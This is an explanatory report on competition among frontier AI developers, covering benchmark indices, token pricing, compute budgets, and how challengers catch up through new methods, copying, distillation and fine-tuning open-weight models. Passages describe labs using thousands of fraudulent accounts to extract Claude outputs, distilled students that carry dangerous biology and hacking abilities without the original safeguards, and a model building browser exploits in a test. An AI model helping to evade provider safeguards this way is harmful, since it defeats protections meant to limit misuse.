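# Competition at the AI frontier: how new developers catch up, and what it does to safety practice

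## The frontier, the companies on it and how performance and cost are measured

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. In December 2026, three American companies, the leading labs, sell frontier models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their challengers, including SpaceXAI, Meta and several Chinese developers, are trying to catch up. The money, chips and time needed to do so determine how many companies can compete at the frontier, and therefore how many companies' safety practices matter.

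The abilities that make these models useful can also make them dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a controlled test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Developers look for such abilities before they release a model and build safeguards against misuse, both of which take time. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can spare that time more easily than one six days ahead, so lead time, the number of months by which one developer leads the next, matters for safety as well as for sales.

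### Basic terms

A language model is a program built around billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer first runs huge amounts of text through the model as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a test or another model scores the attempts. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring approaches more likely.

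Running a finished model does not change its weights. The model takes in a user's tokens and produces new ones, and the developer charges for both. Models increasingly run as agents, taking many steps on their own, such as opening a file, running a command and using the result to decide what to do next.

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10% in China.

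Most frontier models stay on their developers' servers, and customers pay to send text to them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further, and its developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

### Who stands where

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them on its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) puts it five points above its predecessor, which works out to about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the company's fourth model in seven weeks, is third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 18, 2026).

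The challengers are some way behind. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next with 50. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, scored 46. Among models whose weights were already available for download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

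Epoch AI keeps a separate Capabilities Index, which jointly estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models. Its results for the top models are similar. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in early November. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

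The rankings change quickly. On August 12, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 was tied with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the labs in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai (the developer of GLM) and Google. Google was first by October 28, less than eight weeks after that, though only selected users had access to its model at the time (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 twelve days later. Most of the changes have been below the top two, and Anthropic and OpenAI were first and second in both early September and mid-November.

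Entry is still expensive despite the turnover. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from July 2026, counts ten developers working at scale: five American, four Chinese and Mistral in France. The writer argues that capital still determines who can compete, and admits to having underestimated how much of it the challengers could find. Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for repeated attempts with money from their other businesses. The Chinese developers have raised billions from investors, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

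### How a composite index works, and why rankings differ

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A composite index combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents and analyses for business projects that span several weeks | 15% |
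| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office routines across simulated business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions from long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of real open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research procedures on a computer | 15% |
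| | CritPt v2 | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, with separate marks for accuracy and for not guessing | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 very hard exam questions | 10% |

The index score is a weighted average. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. These average to its index score of 26, but a model with quite different strengths could get the same score.

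Some of the components need converting first. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as in chess, partly from comparisons of two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Gemini 4 Neon's rating of 1,700 becomes 0.6, which contributes 9 of the 15 points available. The judges are AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a mix that Artificial Analysis uses to reduce bias toward any one developer's style.

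Each of these choices can raise or lower a model's ranking. In October six models each led at least one of the nine benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 despite being twelve points behind the leader overall. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split Epoch's index by subject and also found that the ranking changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

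The choice of tasks matters as much as their weights. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in fields where it expects frontier models to have the most effect, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on these tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but rates Astra poor at software engineering.

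A new version of an index can also change the gaps between models' scores when the models stay the same. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use when both came out. A new version replaced it within days, and *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, found the two level at 53, although Artificial Analysis still listed Fable first. The October revision widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis had raised the share of the index that rests on private tests or held-out answers to 60%, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model toward the test, and had added more science, where open-weight models are weakest. Either change could account for part of the wider gap, so neither 3 nor 12 reflects only a difference in capability. A gap measured in months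 is easier to interpret than one measured in points. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart.

Benchmarks also differ from real jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Benchmark designers often set out to compare new models with old ones, when the comparison that matters is with people; they favor tasks that are easy to grade; and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Hong and colleagues instead gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the work by the standard they expect of a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%.

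Newer models fell short too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's own index. The tasks come from one employer, so a law firm or a laboratory might get different results. Still, a top score on an index doesn't prove that a model can do a given job as well as the people who hold it. A challenger's model that matches a leading lab's on an index may do worse or better work for customers.

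### Price per token and cost per task

Developers quote prices per million tokens, with one price for input (the text a model takes in) and a higher one for output (the text it produces). The cost per task is what a customer pays for a finished piece of work, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens used by their prices. A model with lower token prices can therefore cost more per task if it uses more tokens.

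In a hypothetical example, Model A costs $15 per million tokens and needs 100,000 tokens to finish a task, so the task costs $1.50. Model B costs only $5 per million tokens but needs 400,000 tokens for the same task, which brings the cost to $2.00, a third more than with Model A.

Something close to this happened in September. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a standard price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice the launch price that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* records. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. Yet at standard prices the average task cost $3.98 with Argon and $3.26 with Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon produced 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra produced 27,000. Argon's output still cost slightly less, about $1.24 against $1.35, so its higher total must come from the input.

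Agents use far more input tokens than output tokens because they reread the record of their work at every step. In the tests of Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis counted 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, a ratio of roughly a hundred to one. Developers give large discounts on input that their systems have recently processed (98% for Fable 5.2), and a change in that discount can matter more to a heavy user than a change in the advertised price. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut its main prices by 20% and its price for recently processed input by 60%.

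A price cut may not lower the bill. Anthropic cut its prices from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), but the cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index rose from $13.04 to $26.54. Both costs are for the highest effort setting, which lets a model work longest on each problem and accounts for much of the expense. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 a task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04.

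Cost per task is also an imperfect measure because it depends on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on the index version that Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* used in September, $3.26 on a later version and $6.24 on the October version, all at the same token prices. Figures from different versions therefore cannot be compared. Outside the index, cost per task also varies with prompt length, the effort setting, the share of repeated input and the software that runs the agent, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes after finding two contradictory published comparisons.

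Within a single version of the index, models with similar scores differ enough in cost to shape competition. In October GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 a task, about an eighth of what Opus 5.5 cost to score 58. On a separate index for coding agents in November, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 at $6.86 a task, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47. A developer can therefore win customers with a model that is slightly less capable than the best one but much cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

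### Models outside the rankings

These rankings cover only models that people outside the company can test. Epoch AI has no data of its own on models that a developer uses only internally. If a leading lab uses its strongest model only internally, the public rankings understate its lead. A challenger that matched Claude Fable 5.2 tomorrow would have caught up with the models Anthropic sells, but could still be well behind those its researchers use.

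## How a lab with less computing power can catch up

Compute is the largest cost of building frontier models and the main reason so few companies do it. More chips let a developer train larger models, test more ideas and serve more customers. A lab with a tenth as many has to get more out of each chip by inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods or training on the output of their models.

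### What frontier compute costs

*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a forecast, estimates the price of the computer system needed to train a frontier model. In 2024 the system needed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $5 billion to $7 billion. In 2025 the same number of newer chips cost $7 billion to $11 billion. For 2026 the forecast took as the minimum OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 chips, one gigawatt of electric power and a price of $35 billion to $45 billion. Such a site takes at least nine months to build and two or three more to fill with chips, so a newcomer could start using one about a year after raising the money. Safe Superintelligence, a startup, had recently raised $2 billion, enough for about a twentieth of the Abilene site.

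Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which spreads the cost over time, but the bills are still very large. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

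Developers use compute for experiments, for the final training run that produces a model, and for serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI puts its spending on running models for users at $1.8 billion. Final training runs took only a small share of the research and development money, and Epoch AI found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A lab that already knew which methods worked could therefore avoid much of the research and development cost.

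OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

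In principle, a well-funded challenger can still find chips, but that may get harder. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total grew threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept growing at that pace from a combined share of 20%, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that the growth can last, since AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year.

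### Effective compute

A challenger that cannot match a leading lab's chips can try to use its own more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

A more efficient method helps a lab with less compute catch up only to the extent that labs with more compute don't benefit from it too. Suppose a leading lab has 100 units of physical compute, a challenger has 10, and both start with an efficiency of 1. The challenger matches the leader's effective compute (physical compute multiplied by efficiency) if its efficiency rises to 10 while the leader's stays at 1. But if both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, their effective compute rises to 200 and 20, and the leader still has ten times as much.

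A tenfold gap is realistic. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines how far invention, copying and distillation could make up the difference. (A challenger can also save compute by starting from an open-weight model and training it further.)

### Inventing better methods

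DeepSeek has developed two well-known techniques. Multi-head latent attention compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps while it writes, so long texts take less memory. Group relative policy optimization simplifies reinforcement learning by removing the need to train a second model to predict scores. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

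A shortage of compute may encourage labs to look for methods that use less of it. A small lab has a lot to gain from such a method. A leading lab that tries an unproven method on its largest training run risks wasting many times as much compute as a small lab would if the method fails.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects the richer labs to innovate at least as fast. They can run more experiments, including the large ones that show whether a method still works at scale. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, also save proportionally more compute as training runs grow. The richer labs also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as DeepSeek's even after adjusting for purchasing power. The biggest advances of the past decade, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from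 Google and OpenAI.

The strongest recent evidence on the other side is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026) reports that Moonshot credits changes in the model's architecture with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, added that a new training algorithm gets the results of 40 trillion tokens of data from only 20 trillion, which halves the cost of reaching a given performance. These are the company's own figures. The 2.5-fold gain is relative to K2, and Anthropic and OpenAI were improving their methods too, so it does not show whether Moonshot gained on them.

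Moonshot also publishes much of what it invents. In March, four months before K3 came out, it described one of the model's components in a technical report. Elon Musk, whose company builds the rival Grok models, publicly praised the report. Any competitor can adopt a published method, and one with ten times the compute can apply it to a much larger model.

### Copying, and the case of DeepSeek-R1

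A lab that copies a rival's method doesn't have to find out for itself what works. Methods spread when researchers talk to each other or change employers, and labs can also reconstruct them from partial information. Even a lab that knows only that a rival has succeeded learns that the effort is worthwhile.

Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and took roughly half as much compute to train.

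Reasoning models spread in a similar way. These models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in late 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to o1 on several benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the 4 × 10²⁵ it estimates for o1.

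If those numbers are right, DeepSeek caught up within months despite a tenfold gap in training compute, but the estimate for o1 is very uncertain. Epoch AI describes it as a guess, and it assumes that OpenAI built o1 from an earlier model, GPT-4o, using relatively little additional compute. DeepSeek also benefited from going second, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked.

The cost of developing R1 is disputed. The best-known figure, about $5.6 million, comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it later trained into R1. That figure covers only V3's final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the reinforcement learning that produced R1. Since final runs account for a small share of research and development compute at the companies Epoch AI has examined, the full cost was probably several times higher. Epoch AI considers many claims about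 R1's low cost overstated. Some critics also say DeepSeek saved money by training on the output of OpenAI's models.

Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, followers have a lot left to work out. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Richer labs also copy, and may do it faster. Epoch AI reports secondhand that Anthropic built its own version of a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

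### Distillation

Distillation helps weaker labs more than stronger ones, because the lab with the best model has no better model to learn from. Leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but that does not make their best models more capable.

To distill a stronger model, the teacher, a developer sends it many prompts and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar text. In the original technique, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the text, but outsiders rarely have access to them, and most people now use "distillation" to mean training on text alone.

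DeepSeek showed in 2025 how well distillation can work. It used R1 to produce 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on them. The table gives the results on AIME (a mathematics competition for high-school students), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Model size means the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

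| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger student models kept much of the teacher's ability, far more than the smaller ones did. From the 32-billion-parameter model to the 1.5-billion-parameter one, scores fell by 10 points on MATH and by 44 on the harder AIME. The amount of compute saved also varied by subject. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, reaching the same scores without distillation would have taken several times as much compute for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH.

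A challenger needs a model that is good at many things, so gains on a single mathematics test are weak evidence that it can catch up. There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distills from larger ones, are probably several times smaller than the originals. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, though the small models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require factual knowledge.

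Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy but concludes from it that distillation can probably reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, though not tenfold. Outsiders also cannot distill a leading lab's best model if the lab keeps it to itself or sells it only to selected customers.

Distillation does not replace reinforcement learning. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model generally has to learn from its own attempts, so the developer has to build the tasks and a way to score the attempts. Access to a stronger model can reduce this work, because the stronger model can write the tasks and do the grading. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader.

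### The accusations against Chinese developers

American suspicions of DeepSeek predate R1. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer service. A US House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood (2026), who quotes that finding in testimony to the committee, adds that V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This alone is weak evidence of distillation, because the web pages developers train on contain a lot of text written by ChatGPT.

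Anthropic published a much more detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on February 23, 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mainly to copy its skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. According to Anthropic, it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It was still watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

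The numbers have grown since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese developers and gives new counts for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
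| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no new count |

The rows cover periods of different lengths, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The quantities look large compared with what distillation requires. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax had collected around 100 billion tokens by February, assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens, several hundred times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. The exchanges may not all have been training material, because Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary development work and Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

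In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

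China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not commented on an earlier accusation, made in June, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) went to press. The ministry did not address the specific charge, since Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method and objects to false accounts and broken terms of service.

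Moonshot has responded most directly. On July 21, after rumors spread that K3 was a distilled model, Huang Zhenxin denied that it was a copy of any existing one, according to Li. A day later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 with the help of American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable was released to the public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Several AI researchers also called the accusation political and noted that the output of an AI model has no copyright protection.

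Fable is unlikely to have contributed much to K3 given the timing, but older models might have, since Moonshot could have used them for months. The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted date from May to July, so Moonshot could have used the earlier ones in the last stages of K3's training and saved the rest for later models.

None of these figures measures how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. But Anthropic competes with these companies and cites distillation in support of export controls on chips, so it has an interest in a high estimate. According to Li, OpenAI's Dean Ball, who has no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, has acknowledged that distillation cannot account for K3's performance. Moonshot may well have distilled American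 models on a large scale and still developed most of K3's ability through its own work.

Distillation also affects safety. Many of a leading lab's safeguards are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and a student trained on the answers does not acquire those programs. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the training text contains little about either subject. If the developer releases the student's weights, anyone can use those abilities without the original safeguards.

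### From a compute gap to months

An illustrative calculation shows what distillation could be worth in time. Suppose a challenger has a tenth of a leading lab's compute and distillation makes its own compute go four times as far. The remaining gap is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5-fold. The challenger's lag is the time that the leader took to grow by that factor:

lag in months = 12 × log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

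If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 2.5-fold gap puts a lab 4.8 months behind. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. At that rate, the same gap is a lag of seven to eight months.

| Leader's growth per year | Lag with a tenfold gap | Lag with a 2.5-fold gap |
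|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 20 months | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 17 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 5 months |

Epoch AI's estimate covers only physical compute. If the leader's methods also become a little more than twice as efficient each year, its effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and the bottom row applies. The faster the frontier grows, the fewer months of lag a given gap represents, but the challenger has to grow just as fast to keep the gap from widening.

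Measured lags are similar. According to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. If effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 2.4-fold. If the gap in physical compute is tenfold, Chinese labs have made up the remaining factor of about four through some mix of invention, copying and distillation. This is a rough check, because the gap in total compute budgets can be larger than the gap in compute used to train any one model.

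Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, according to Epoch AI. The two figures are consistent only if the frontier has recently been moving faster than usual, because at its average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months.

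Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can depend heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated how long before K3's release American models had reached the same level. The gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, using preliminary scores. Measured against the long-term trend on Epoch AI's index, it was about six months. The blogger puts more trust in Epoch AI's index, partly because the Artificial Analysis index at the time gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

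In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated a longer lag of about eight months, based partly on private tests that outsiders cannot check. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that DeepSeek's model was well tuned for public benchmarks and weaker elsewhere, but also that an evaluator could skew the result by overlooking errors in how it tested some of the models.

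All of these estimates describe the past, not how long a challenger will need to reach today's frontier. That time is usually longer when the leader is improving faster. Extrapolating from the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 estimated that they would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic released it to selected users in April 2026.

### Whether efficiency is enough

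One argument that efficiency can make up for compute is that Chinese developers have nearly matched their American rivals with far less money and under American restrictions on chip exports. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart in performance, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In July K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first in a public ranking of models that build web pages. The average lag has also stayed within months while the leading labs multiplied their compute.

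K3 shows the limits of this argument. None of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published with it tested demanding mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. K3 also seems to be larger than some of the models it beat. scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has roughly 1.5 trillion parameters, about half as many as K3. If so, size as well as efficiency contributed to K3's results.

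A lab also needs compute after training, to serve its users. Li reports that within 48 hours of K3's release, demand had nearly exhausted Moonshot's server capacity, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Better training methods had given Moonshot a model that many people wanted, but it didn't have enough chips to serve them all. The shortage limits Moonshot's revenue, and therefore how much compute it can buy for its next model.

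The gap may also widen. American companies are building data centers with millions of chips, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold back their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI notes that Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. Leading labs can also run more copies of better models to speed up their research. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios has argued that labs that depend on distillation will be in a weaker position as American companies get better at detecting it.

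Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. The evidence since then supports that view. K3 narrowed the usual seven-month lag of Chinese models to about four to five months on Epoch AI's index. So far, efficiency has allowed labs with less compute to follow several months behind the frontier, but it has not put any of them ahead. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American.

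## Building on a model that another company has released

A challenger that distills a rival's model works only from the model's answers. If the rival has published the weights, the challenger can train the model itself further. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, did this in 2026 with a Chinese open-weight model. The result came close to the best coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI at a much lower price.

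### From a general model to a specialist

The company starts with an open-weight model that already handles language, general knowledge and a good deal of reasoning. It then usually adds two stages of training. The first is continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but mostly on text from the field the company cares about. The second is reinforcement learning on tasks like those its customers bring. The company pays for these two stages, but not for the first training run or the experiments that the original developer needed to get that run right.

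In March, Cursor's research team published an unusually detailed account of the process, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its base, partly for its programming knowledge and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many smaller networks and only a few of them process each token. It uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for any one token, so running it costs much less than its full size suggests.

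Cursor first trained K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code. To check that this stage was worth the money, the team trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model on different amounts of the same data, then gave each identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the first stage also scored higher after reinforcement learning.

For the reinforcement learning, the model practiced in copies of Cursor's product, with the tools that customers' agents use. The model attempted each task several times. The scoring rewarded code that worked, was concise and followed good engineering practice, and penalized unnecessary steps, most heavily on easy tasks. The table compares the finished model with its base. The scores in brackets are Moonshot's own results for K2.5, and the rest are from Cursor's tests.

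| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 |

The gain was largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming tasks, Composer 2 scored less than a point above Moonshot's published score for the base model.

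Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. A developer found the name in an identifier in Cursor's software, and co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the omission, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) and said the use was part of an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

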